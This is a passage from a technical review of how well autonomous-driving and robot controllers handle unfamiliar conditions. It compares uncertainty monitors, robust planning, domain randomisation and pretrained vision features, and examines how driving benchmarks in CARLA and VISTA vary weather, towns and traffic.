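For each monitor, the team took the highest score in every one-second window. They set the alarm threshold using scores from a healthy network's laps in sunny weather, so the monitors needed no examples of failure. They compared dropout and ensembles with SelfOracle, which uses reconstruction error, and with ThirdEye, which derives a score from a map of the image regions that influence the steering.

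The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 samples | 22%, 96% | 26%, 83% | 63%, 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42%, 100% | 91%, 89% | 100%, 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 98%, 93% |
| SelfOracle | 72%, 95% | 44%, 84% | 65%, 57% |
| ThirdEye | 19%, 94% | 12%, 75% | 43%, 95% |

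Ensembles did best overall, and dropout's high recall came with many false alarms. Using 64 or 128 dropout samples instead of 32 didn't help. In the extreme-weather test, 58% of the five-network ensemble's alarms were false. The paper's abstract says ensembles catch most failures without false alarms, even with few networks, which matches only some of the results in the table. The study doesn't split the results further, so we can't tell whether snow was harder to detect than night.

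The team's main summary score makes low precision easy to overlook. It is called *F*₃ and combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P R}{9P + R}$$

This formula weights recall heavily because a missed failure is considered worse than a false alarm. With a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 1, it still gives about 0.88.

SelfOracle beat the five-network ensemble in extreme weather but caught only 57% of the failures by faulty networks. This is to be expected, because it detects only unusual images. Snow at night looks nothing like the sunny training images, but when a badly trained network drives in sunshine, the images look familiar until the car starts to leave the road.

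Warning time affected recall more in mild weather than in extreme weather. With five networks, recall in mild weather fell from 100% with one second of warning to 97% with two seconds and 70% with three. In extreme weather, it stayed at 100% at all three warning times.

Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny laps, which could explain that perfect score. An alarm that sounded continuously whenever it snowed would catch every failure in the snow at every warning time, and the many seconds in which the car drove safely through the snow would not count as false alarms. The results therefore show that ensembles can distinguish sunny driving from the moments before a failure in bad weather, but not that they can distinguish those moments from safe driving in the same weather.

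The networks that produced the scores probably weren't driving during the recordings either, since the recordings came from an earlier study and the team had to train new networks for dropout and ensembles. The team also reported each method at the threshold level that worked best on these failures, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

Even so, this is better evidence than the 2018 study for using ensembles to detect unfamiliar weather. A car could use such a warning to slow down when conditions differ from its training data, but it would need another way to tell when it is about to fail during a snowy drive.

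### Confidence under growing shift

A useful monitor should become less confident as conditions get worse, such as when light snow turns heavy. Ovadia and colleagues examined this with image classifiers by adding blur, noise and other corruptions at increasing strengths. For every method they tested, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell as the corruption increased.

Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered images and under small shifts but did worse than other methods as the shift grew. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, generally held up best, often with only five networks, but they also became less well calibrated.

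Any rule with a fixed confidence threshold can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a controller brakes when its confidence drops below 0.7, and in clear weather its commands with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. In fog, commands with the same confidence might be right only half the time, and the car would still carry them out. A developer who has no foggy data can't measure or correct for this difference.

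### Planning around disagreement

A controller can also use disagreement to choose a safer action. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble in which each network estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. Their method, robust imitative planning, looks for the path that does best under the most pessimistic network:

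$$y^* = \arg\max_y\; \min_k\; \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the sensor input, *y* a candidate path and *q*ₖ the probability density that network *k* gives it. A further term rewards paths that lead towards the destination. Take three paths at an unfamiliar junction, with these log densities:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left | −1 | −10 | −7 | −10 | −6.0 |
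| Sharp right | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6.0 |
| Gentle curve | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 |

Network 1 alone would turn sharply left and network 2 sharply right. The worst-case rule picks the gentle curve, which no network rates poorly. Averaging picks the same path here. Both rules fail if all the networks rate the same wrong path highest, as they would after learning the same shortcut.

Filos and colleagues built a test called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. They trained controllers in one town, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that weren't right-angled, none of which occurs in that town. The worst-case rule completed 87% of those turns, against 74% for a comparable method that used a single network. On hills it completed 87.5%, against 70%, but averaging did better still, at 97.5%.

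Roundabouts were much harder. With the worst-case rule, the controller completed only 42% of them, about twice as many as with the single network. When the demonstrations contain no roundabouts, there may be no candidate path that is safe and also gets an acceptable score from every network.

For each method, the team also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's disagreement about the chosen path, measured by the variance of its log density, was a useful warning. The single network's estimate of how unlikely the path was could not identify the crashes. A network chooses a bad path because it rates that path highly, so its rating is of little use as a check.

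These tests varied the shape of the road but not the weather, and the cars used laser scans (LiDAR) instead of camera images. Their main lesson for a camera-based controller is that disagreement can be worth acting on even when it is too imprecise to serve as an alarm.

### Monitors for robot arms

Much of the recent work on monitors concerns robots that handle objects. Their controllers are often generative policies, which sample a short sequence of actions from a learned distribution, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so a monitor can compare them.

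*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel. At each step, it measures how much the predicted distribution of actions has changed from the previous prediction for the same future moments, and it adds up these changes over the run. A robot that keeps switching between going left and going right soon builds up a high total. Setting the alarm threshold near the 95th percentile of final totals from successful runs limits false alarms to about 5% of runs, provided that new runs resemble those runs. This is far more useful than a per-frame limit, because a run contains many frames and each could raise a false alarm.

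In one simulated task, two robots had to close boxes with unfamiliar dimensions, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Three monitors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every successful attempt. They had correctly detected that the boxes looked different. Sentinel's consistency check caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes.

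The consistency check caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robots mostly failed by steadily pursuing a wrong plan. A steering network that steadily follows a shadow off the road would be equally hard for it to detect. Agia therefore added a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to assess from video whether the robot was making progress. Together they caught 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate was seven percentage points higher. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, also took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled beside a box, but a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 200 metres in that time.

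Simpler scores have done poorly on these robots. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing gives 0.5. Uncertainty from the model's own output probabilities scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The Mahalanobis distance in feature space scored 0.67 on tasks from the monitor's training data but only 0.51 on new ones. So a distance score that worked perfectly in the two-feature example can be nearly useless when many harmless things change at once.

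Another approach is to train the monitor on failures. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) first trains a detector on images from successful and failed runs. A second network then takes the current image and the robot's proposed actions and predicts how the detector would represent the scene after those actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted scene looks too much like a failure. This method is aimed at the third target, because a bad proposed action can trigger an alarm even in a familiar scene.

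Liu and colleagues' comparison shows a trade-off between accuracy and early warning. On one policy, a monitor called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm 16% of the way through a failed run on average, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so its early alarms were mostly uninformative. On another policy, FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 but gave its warning 81% of the way through, counting missed failures as 100%. Across four simulated settings, ReAP averaged 0.80 and gave its warning 41% of the way through. When the researchers replaced the proposed actions with actions from a different run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, which suggests that it uses the action.

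The predictor added about 14 milliseconds to each decision on a data-centre graphics card, so speed does not necessarily rule out a similar monitor for cars. Training data is a bigger obstacle, because a robot can drop a plate hundreds of times, but a car's failures would have to come mostly from a simulator. The monitor's training data would then differ from the conditions it meets on real roads.

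### Recognising what the weather hides

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that take both images and text can identify which parts of a scene are missing, as human drivers in fog often can. The benchmark contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice test questions about real drives in rain, sleet, snow, fog and normal weather. Each question comes with a camera image and overhead views of the LiDAR and radar data. Some questions ask whether a particular object is fully visible, partly visible or invisible to one of the sensors. Others ask which sensor to trust, where the danger is or what the car should do.

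GPT-5 judged visibility correctly in 44% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 54%, though newer models have since replaced both. They scored 19% and 28%, respectively, on identifying which sensor gave the most reliable view, and 54% and 72% on judging whether a proposed path was safe. But when a question called for a cautious action, they chose it 92% and nearly 100% of the time.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize when caution is needed but often can't identify the danger. The high scores for caution may overstate the models' ability to recognize that need, because a model that always prefers the careful answer will do well on questions where that answer is correct, however poorly it interprets the fog. To rule this out, a test would also need clear-weather scenes in which slowing down is wrong.

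Many of the models were worse at judging visibility in bad weather, but GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 54% in sleet, and Gemini did about equally well in fog and in normal weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped refine the visibility labels and questions, which could favour its own answers, although human annotators checked the questions afterwards.

Information about what is hidden would be more useful to a driving controller than a general alarm. If the controller detects that fog hides everything beyond 30 metres, it can choose a speed at which the car can stop within that distance. A single uncertainty score doesn't specify how far the car can see.

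### Can any detector cover every shift?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that a method trained only on familiar data can't be guaranteed to detect every kind of unfamiliar data in several general settings, including one where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

Any usable monitor raises no alarm on most normal images. If a car moves to a district where every image is of this kind but right turns are ten times as common as in training, the distribution has shifted and the controller may fail more often. The monitor still raises no alarm, because no single image is unusual enough. A film of ice that looks exactly like water is even harder to detect. The same image can come from a safe road or a dangerous one, so no function of that image can distinguish them, however much data the developer collects.

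The usual reply is that a car needs to detect only the shifts that both occur and do harm. Fang and colleagues point out that the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, and they identify settings in which detection is learnable. Snow, fog, darkness and low sun make a short list, and a developer can collect examples of each and test a monitor on them.

The strength of this reply depends on how complete the list is. It is fairly convincing for weather, because the same conditions return every year. It is weaker for objects and surroundings. NVIDIA's team in Las Vegas presumably hadn't listed new banners and fencing as a hazard before these stopped the car from keeping its lane. Also, a developer with enough examples of snow to test the monitor could add some of them to the controller's training data instead. A monitor is most valuable in conditions that nobody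 thought to record, but its performance in those conditions is also the hardest to establish.

### After an alarm

An alarm prevents a crash only if the car can switch to a safer action, such as slowing down, stopping, choosing a more cautious path, handing control to a simpler controller or asking a human to take over. All of these have drawbacks. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stops in a snowy lane becomes an obstacle.

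The right threshold therefore depends on the response. Let *p* be the probability of a crash, *L* its cost, *s* the share of crashes that a response prevents and *c* the cost of the response. Responding is worthwhile if

$$p\,s\,L > c$$

Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down, and slowing down prevents half of all crashes. The car should then slow down whenever *p*, the probability of a crash if it carries on unchanged, exceeds 1 in 5,000. If stopping prevents 95% of crashes but is 20 times as bad as slowing down, the car should stop only when *p* exceeds about 1 in 240. Having several levels of warning makes sense because each response has its own threshold. However, these thresholds require *p* to be a real probability, and most uncertainty scores are not.

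A warning three seconds ahead may be enough for automatic braking but not for handing control to a human driver, who needs time to look up, understand the scene and act. A backup controller avoids that delay, but it should not rely on the same camera and training data as the first, because fog that obscures the camera's view would probably impair both controllers.

Alarms also differ in how long they last. An unfamiliar obstacle is gone after a few seconds, whereas snow may continue for the whole journey. Slowing down briefly does not help in snow, because the alarm will sound again at the next frame. The car has to be able to drive at a speed that is safe in snow, reach a safe place to stop, or not set out.

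Most of the studies above measured the alarms without testing a response to them. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on real robots but did not let them change what the robots did. Filos and colleagues tested a response in an extended version of their method, in which the car asks an expert for a demonstration whenever the networks disagree too much, then uses it to update the networks. Success on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which, unlike a passenger, is always available and responds at once. The researchers also warn that networks updated this way can forget what they knew before, so a car that learns to handle snow during a drive might get worse at driving in the sun.

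## Which changes of condition do most harm, and does wider training data help?

A controller needs fewer alarms if it can drive in the conditions that would set them off. To build such a controller, a developer has to know which conditions do most harm and what kind of extra training data helps. Amir Mallak and Alaa Maalouf studied both questions in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (February 2026) by changing a controller's surroundings one factor at a time.

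### Five factors

Mallak and Maalouf describe every test environment by five factors: scene (countryside or city), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). Their main training environment is the countryside on a dry summer day with cars. An otherwise identical city environment is one change away, and the same city environment at night is two changes away. If a controller trained in several environments, they count changes from the nearest one.

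The factors allow 96 combinations, though some, such as snow in summer, are unlikely. The tests use 16. They cover five of the eight environments that differ from the main training environment in one factor, seven of the 24 that differ in two, and three of the 34 that differ in three.

The controllers drove in VISTA, the simulator built from real recordings, and set both steering and throttle. Each attempt lasted at most 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or 6.7 seconds, and ended early if the car left its lane or hit something. Every controller had 100 attempts in each environment. These are the average drops from the score in the training environment when one factor changed:

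| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Countryside to city | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that developers should first collect data at night and in dense cities. This advice is sensible, but the ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, especially for rain.

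All the rainy tests took place in the city, so a controller trained in the dry countryside faced a new scene as well as rain. Only one controller had trained in the dry city by day, so only its result can show the effect of rain alone. It scored 93.1% in the rain, 6.9 points short of a perfect score. The 7% figure therefore appears to come from a single controller in a single environment. That controller was also one of the strongest in the study, with a pretrained vision network and three training environments.

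The figure for night, by contrast, averages over strong and weak controllers. A controller with the same pretrained network but only one training environment lost just 7.9 points at night, so others must have lost far more than 31%. The loss in rain might have been much larger if the weaker controllers had been tested with rain as the only change. Snow has no separate figure because it occurred only in winter.

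Even the smallest drop would be serious on a real road. If failures are independent, a controller that gets through 93% of 6.7-second attempts would get through a full minute only about half the time.

### Why the drops don't add up

Moving from the countryside by day to the city at night caused an average drop of 28.6%, less than the drop from either change alone. If the effects were additive, the drop would have been about 62%.

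This is clearer for the controller with one training environment and features from BLIP-2, a pretrained model that links images to text. It scored 60.6% in the dry city by day and 92.1% in the countryside at night. Subtracting both losses from 100% gives a prediction of 52.7% for the city at night, and multiplying the two scores gives 55.8%. The controller actually scored 84.8% there, so darkness seems to have made the city easier.

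Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness removes. That could explain the controller's result in the city at night, but the same controller also did better in the rainy city (80.7%) than in the dry one.

A more general explanation is that the streets were different. VISTA can shift the viewpoint of a recording, but the weather and the road both come from the original drive. A rainy city recording and a dry one are two separate drives, possibly on different streets, and the dry one may have had sharper bends or narrower lanes. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on almost the same set of environments, and four of its five controllers also did better in the rainy city than in the dry one. Its version of the simulator used about two hours of real driving. Divided evenly among the eight combinations of scene,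 season, weather and time in the tests, that is 15 minutes each, so one difficult street could easily affect a result.

Some combinations of changes did more harm than their separate effects suggest. Performance fell by 81% when conditions changed from spring to summer and from day to night together. The separate drops for summer to spring and day to night add up to only 46%, although this is a loose comparison because the season changes in opposite directions and the controllers differ. Going from autumn to spring lowered performance by 84.6%, the largest single-factor drop reported. Changes in trees and light hardly seem enough to explain this, since going from summer to autumn lowered performance by less than 10%. A different road or a very small training set could be part of the reason. The one autumn-trained controller that the paper describes learned from a single recording.

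The choice of environments also distorts the averages by number of changes:

| Controller | No change | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no pretraining | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The BLIP-2 controller seems to do better after three changes of condition than after one, but a fourth or fifth three-change environment could easily reverse the order. The three-change average covers only three environments, including the snowy countryside, where the controller scored 98.7%. The five one-change environments include the dry city by day, where it had its worst result.

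Mallak and Maalouf also tested controllers that received 16 consecutive frames instead of one. The transformer version fell only from 61.0% to 60.5% after one change. They describe such controllers as more resilient to a first change, but 61% in the training environment is already poor.

### Why was rain so mild?

A 7% drop is hard to reconcile with the result for the dropout controller in the clear-noon study, which never completed its roundabout turn safely in the rain. Neither study tested the other's controllers, so any explanation for the difference is a hypothesis.

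One difference is the training data. The controller behind the 7% figure had trained by day and by night, in the countryside and in the city. Michelmore and colleagues trained theirs on small grey images of a few simulated scenes at clear noon. But a convolutional network in *See Less, Drive Better* scored 0.69 in the rainy city, although it had no pretraining and had trained only in the dry summer countryside. A controller can therefore avoid a total collapse without pretraining or varied driving data.

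The task may matter more. Small errors have little time to compound in 6.7 seconds of lane keeping. The roundabout required a sharp turn, and a single boundary crossing made the whole drive unsafe. The rain also differed, since VISTA's came from real daytime recordings while CARLA renders its rain and reflections.

The dropout controller's collapse may also have been due to chance in training. The variational controller, which shared its early layers with the dropout controller, lost only six points in the rain, close to the 7% in the newer study. Retraining the dropout controller from several different starting weights would show whether its collapse was typical. This experiment would take few resources and seems the best one to do first.

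### More recordings or different ones?

Mallak and Maalouf report that the average score in unfamiliar conditions rose 11.8 points, from 45.4% with five spring training recordings to 57.2% with 14 summer ones. With five summer recordings, the same type of controller scored 52.4%, so most of the gain (7.0 points) came from the change of season and 4.8 points came from having more recordings. A controller trained on the single autumn recording scored 51.5%, higher than the one trained on five spring recordings.

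They also recommend training on winter snow if only one factor is likely to change, because the snow-trained controller scored 97.95% in that case. But only one of the 16 environments differs by a single factor from the snowy countryside with cars, and that is the snowy countryside with animals. The score shows that swapping cars for animals did little harm, but it doesn't show that training on snow prepares a controller for night or for the city. After two changes, the snow-trained controller did about as well as the summer-trained one (49.1% against 50.0%).

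The experiment on diversity is more informative. All three controllers in it used BLIP-2 features. One trained only in the summer countryside by day, another also trained there at night, and a third added the dry city by day:

| Test environment | One training environment | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, dry summer day | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| City, dry day | 60.6% | 70.1% | (in training) |
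| City, rainy day | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Countryside, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Countryside, winter snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

The paper highlights the rise in the dry city from 60.6% to 70.1%, at a cost of less than two points in the original environment. The added environment was the countryside at night, so this controller improved in the city without any city data. Perhaps night driving made it rely less on some feature of daylight. Or the rise may be partly chance. If each score comes from 100 independent attempts, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 6.7 points. (The controllers drove the same routes, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise.)

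Adding night data also lowered the score in the countryside at night with animals, from 86.2% to 80.8%, even though the new data was closer to this test than any of the earlier training data was. This unexpected drop is another reason to treat differences of this size with caution.

Adding dry city driving to the training set had a clearer effect. It raised the score in the rainy city by 14 points, about three standard errors, even though the controller had still never driven in the rain. Lack of experience on city streets had apparently hurt its performance there more than lack of experience in rain.

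Studies on larger real driving datasets also suggest that the choice of data matters. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that slightly increasing the number of examples of rare situations can greatly improve driving in those situations, and that with enough data a controller can handle new combinations of scenes and actions. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the benefit of more data differs considerably between lane keeping, lane changes and turns.

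Training data from one place can also help in another if the situation is the same, so a controller trained without roadworks can learn a good deal about them from one city. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructs driving scenes from dashcam videos of roadworks. Training on scenes from Los Angeles alone reduced the average error of a predicted path from 1.39 to 0.94 metres and improved predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities. Adding more cities helped further.

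### Domain randomisation

Developers can also create variety artificially through domain randomisation, which varies the irrelevant properties of a simulated scene at random so that a network can't rely on any of them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues used this method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to train networks to locate objects on a table. The simulator gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern, and varied the lights, the camera position and the other objects in view. Although the simulated scenes didn't look realistic, the networks located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

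The number of textures mattered more than the number of images. With 10,000 training images, performance dropped sharply if the images used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. With enough varied data, a network with random starting weights did nearly as well as one pretrained on real photographs, which the team had expected to need. Pretraining helped mainly when there were few images.

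Varying one property of the training scenes did not make up for a lack of variety in another. When the team removed the other objects from the scenes but kept the random textures, the average error on real photographs containing other objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the idea as a loss averaged over relevant properties *x* and irrelevant ones *e*:

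$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,e}\,[\,\ell(o(x,e),\,y)\,]$$

Here *o*(*x*, *e*) is the image and *y* is the correct output. If *y* doesn't depend on *e*, minimising this loss encourages the network to ignore *e*.

The two-feature steering controller shows why this can work when more noon data doesn't. At noon, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives zero error. Now suppose that the shadow is missing from a share *q* of the training images, as it would be in rain. The loss becomes

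$$L = m\,\big[(1-q)(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + q\,(w_1-1)^2\big]$$

For any *q* between 0 and 1, only the correct weights, (1, 0), give zero error. The data therefore identify the right rule even if only 1% of the training images are rainy, whereas without rainy images, adding a million more noon images would leave the rule undetermined. At 1%, however, gradient descent corrects the error that appears only in rain about 400 times more slowly than it fits the noon images, so a developer who stops training early may see little benefit. Showing the rainy images more often would speed up this correction.

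The method depends on someone correctly deciding what is irrelevant. Road texture is irrelevant to steering along a dry lane, but it can be the only visible sign of ice. A controller that learned to ignore texture would steer well in the dry lane but drive too fast on ice.

### The same street in new weather

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, avoid the problem of different streets by altering real camera images. Their benchmark, navdream, starts with 2,304 city scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of real drives. An image generator called Flux changes each scene's appearance but leaves its layout almost unchanged. The ten styles include heavy rain, heavy snow, sunrise, sunset and dust, but not night. Others are less natural, such as a faded old photograph and a toy-like computer game.

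The repainted images keep the same layout, so the correct path stays the same. If a planner (here, a network that outputs a path for the next four seconds) does worse on them, the change in appearance is the likely cause.

The benchmark scores each path by multiplying penalties by a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} S_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} w_m S_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} w_m}$$

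The penalties cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The other terms cover progress, lane keeping, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. A path that causes a collision can score zero, however smooth it is.

Wang and colleagues compared three planners. LTF outputs a single path, DiffusionDrive gradually refines noisy candidate paths, and GTRS-Dense scores a long list of fixed candidates. Each had an ordinary version, a version trained with domain randomisation, and a version that used DINOv3, a pretrained vision network whose weights stayed frozen while the rest of the planner trained. For the randomised version, the team used five of the styles on 40% of the scenes. They tested all the planners on the other five styles and the remaining scenes. These are the drops in score from the original images to the repainted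 ones:

| Planner | Ordinary | Randomised styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The frozen versions achieved this robustness without training on any repainted images. On the original images, they scored about as well as the ordinary planners, or slightly better.

This is strong evidence about changes of appearance, and it is much better controlled than the comparison between city streets. It also confirms that a change of appearance alone can make a planner leave the road. The ordinary LTF stayed in the drivable area in 92.4% of the original scenes but in 87.5% of the repainted ones.

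The comparison is somewhat unfair to domain randomisation, though. It used only five styles, whereas Tobin and colleagues needed 1,000 sets of textures, and using hundreds of styles might have closed much of the gap. The frozen network also differed from the original networks in size and design as well as pretraining.

The test is also open-loop, as the paper acknowledges, so a drop of 1% could grow once small errors accumulate. Because the repainting preserves the layout, it leaves out part of what makes bad weather difficult. Real snow can cover the lane markings, and a human driver would slow down for it, but navdream still uses the path the driver took in the original weather as the reference.

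### Frozen or fine-tuned

A developer who starts with a pretrained vision network can freeze its weights or fine-tune them, which means continuing to train them on driving data. Wang and colleagues tried both with a smaller version of DINOv3 in LTF. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On the repainted images, the frozen version fell to 84.5 and the fine-tuned one to 79.9. The ordinary LTF had scored 76.0 there, so the fine-tuned version's improvement was less than half the frozen version's.

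This result fits the simple account of underspecification given earlier. Training on the driving data does not penalise changes that make the features less stable in snow, so fine-tuning can make such a change if it slightly reduces the error in familiar weather.

In *FROST-Drive*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue for freezing. They kept the vision encoder of a vision-language model fixed and report that this generalised better than intensive adaptation to driving. By contrast, *ReDrive* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the encoder raised a planning score from 85.7 to 89.2. These findings are compatible, because the *ReDrive* figure comes from a standard planning test and the loss reported in *The Constant Eye* appeared in unfamiliar conditions. A developer who looks only at the standard score would choose fine-tuning and might not discover the loss until the system had to drive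 in conditions such as snow.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained planners to make their own features resemble those of a frozen pretrained network, then discarded that network before driving. With one planner, this scored almost the same as using DINOv3 directly (83.7 against 83.8) and cut the time per decision from 65 milliseconds to 20. The gains carried over to a different, closed-loop simulator without further training. DiffusionDrive's overall score there rose from 22.2 to 28.6, though one of the three planners did slightly worse on the hardest scenes. Scores on the ordinary test fell when the guiding network had random weights instead of pretrained ones, so the benefit came from what the network had learned. The study didn't vary the weather.

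Speed was a bigger problem for Mallak and Maalouf. Frozen features raised their transformer's average score in unfamiliar conditions from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%. The best result came from BLIP-2, which needed about 2.4 seconds for each decision, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 33 metres. Features from the DINO family of networks gave a score of 84.0% and took roughly 40 milliseconds, about 2.4 times as long as the plain transformer.

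Freezing by itself doesn't prevent shortcuts. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that general-purpose vision networks keep details of the sky, vegetation and buildings, which a planner can learn to rely on. In the two-feature example, if a frozen network passes on both the lane position and the shadow edge, a controller trained at noon will still give them equal weight. Freezing helps when the features the controller uses barely change with the weather.

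*See Less, Drive Better* hides a random half of the image patches from the controller at every frame. Neighbouring features overlap so much that the controller still gets enough information about the scene, but it can't depend on any particular patch. The average score in unfamiliar conditions rose from 84.2% to 90.4%.

### Where must the coverage come from?

This work has led to two positions. One is that a controller can drive safely only in or near the conditions its driving data covers. The other is that a vision network pretrained on general images can supply much of that coverage, so the driving data needs to teach only how to drive.

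The case for pretraining is strongest when only the appearance changes. The BLIP-2 controller trained in the summer countryside scored 99.1% in winter snow, while the convolutional network without pretraining in *See Less, Drive Better* scored 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recording snow is slow and depends on the season, so avoiding some of it would be very useful to developers. A pretrained network may also help in conditions that nobody thought to record.

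The case for driving data is strongest when the road or the task changes. With the same pretrained features, the BLIP-2 controller scored only 60.6% in the dry city. A vision network can recognise a junction without showing how to drive through it. A controller also can't learn from general photographs how much to slow down on snow, because they don't record the speeds a careful driver chose.

The positions are also closer than they seem, because pretraining is itself a kind of coverage. *S2Planner* (2026) reports that DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images, and a set that large almost certainly includes many wet and snowy streets. The repainted styles were new to the planner but probably not to its vision network, which would help explain the result. How the planner would perform in conditions that are rare in both datasets remains an open question.

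A team could separate the two explanations by training the same controller with and without pretrained features, each on noon recordings alone and on recordings from all weathers, and then testing all four versions on the same roads in the rain. If pretraining supplies the missing coverage, adding rainy recordings should barely improve the controller with pretrained features. If driving data is essential, the recordings should help it nearly as much as they help the controller without those features. Mallak and Maalouf come close to this design, but the data they added contained new streets and darkness but no rain.

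To find out whether pretraining helps because the pretraining pictures already include the weather, someone would have to remove the snowy pictures and retrain the vision network. That would take a lot of compute for a network the size of DINOv3 but would be feasible for a small one. If the controller then failed in snow, its robustness had come from the snowy pictures. If it still drove well, the network had learned something more general about the shape of streets, and we would have more reason to trust it in weather that neither dataset contains.

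## How should an evaluation vary the conditions?

The obvious way to test a controller in unfamiliar weather is to leave some weather out of its training data and then make it drive there. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this when they introduced CARLA in 2017, and they held out a town as well. Their imitation-learning controller learned from about 14 hours of human driving in one town and four kinds of weather. It then completed these shares of its test trips:

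| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 95% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| One turn | 89% | 90% | 59% | 48% |
| Any route, no traffic | 86% | 84% | 40% | 44% |
| Any route, with traffic | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |

New weather made almost no difference, while a new town halved the success rate on the harder tasks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained several kinds of weather but only one town. So these results don't show that new weather is easier to generalise to than new streets. A controller trained in four towns at clear noon might have produced the opposite pattern.

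The choice of held-out weather also affects the results. A second system in the study, with separate programs for perception and planning, completed 94% of trips on any route without traffic in the new weather, but only 80% in the weather its developers had used. Its perception software happened to work better in the two test weathers. New conditions are not always harder, and two are too few to average out such differences.

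### Newer tests in CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe CARLA's new weathers as "derivatives" of the training weathers. Their benchmark, NoCrash, still used four training weathers, two test weathers and two towns. The main changes were three levels of traffic and a stricter rule for collisions. In the original CARLA test, a car could hit something and still succeed by reaching its destination, but in NoCrash a serious collision ends the trip as a failure.

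Their controller had completed 90% of the original test's trips with traffic in the new town and weather. On NoCrash it did much worse as traffic increased:

| Traffic | Training conditions | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

Changing the town and the weather together lowered the score by only seven points on empty streets, while dense traffic lowered it by 55 points even in familiar surroundings. The older benchmark carefully varied the surroundings but largely missed traffic density, which did the most harm.

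More training data didn't reliably improve the controllers. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and 10 hours gave the best result in most tests. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the added hours. For example, a stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so a controller can learn to apply no throttle when its speed is zero. Some of their controllers stopped and never set off again, and this happened more often with more data.

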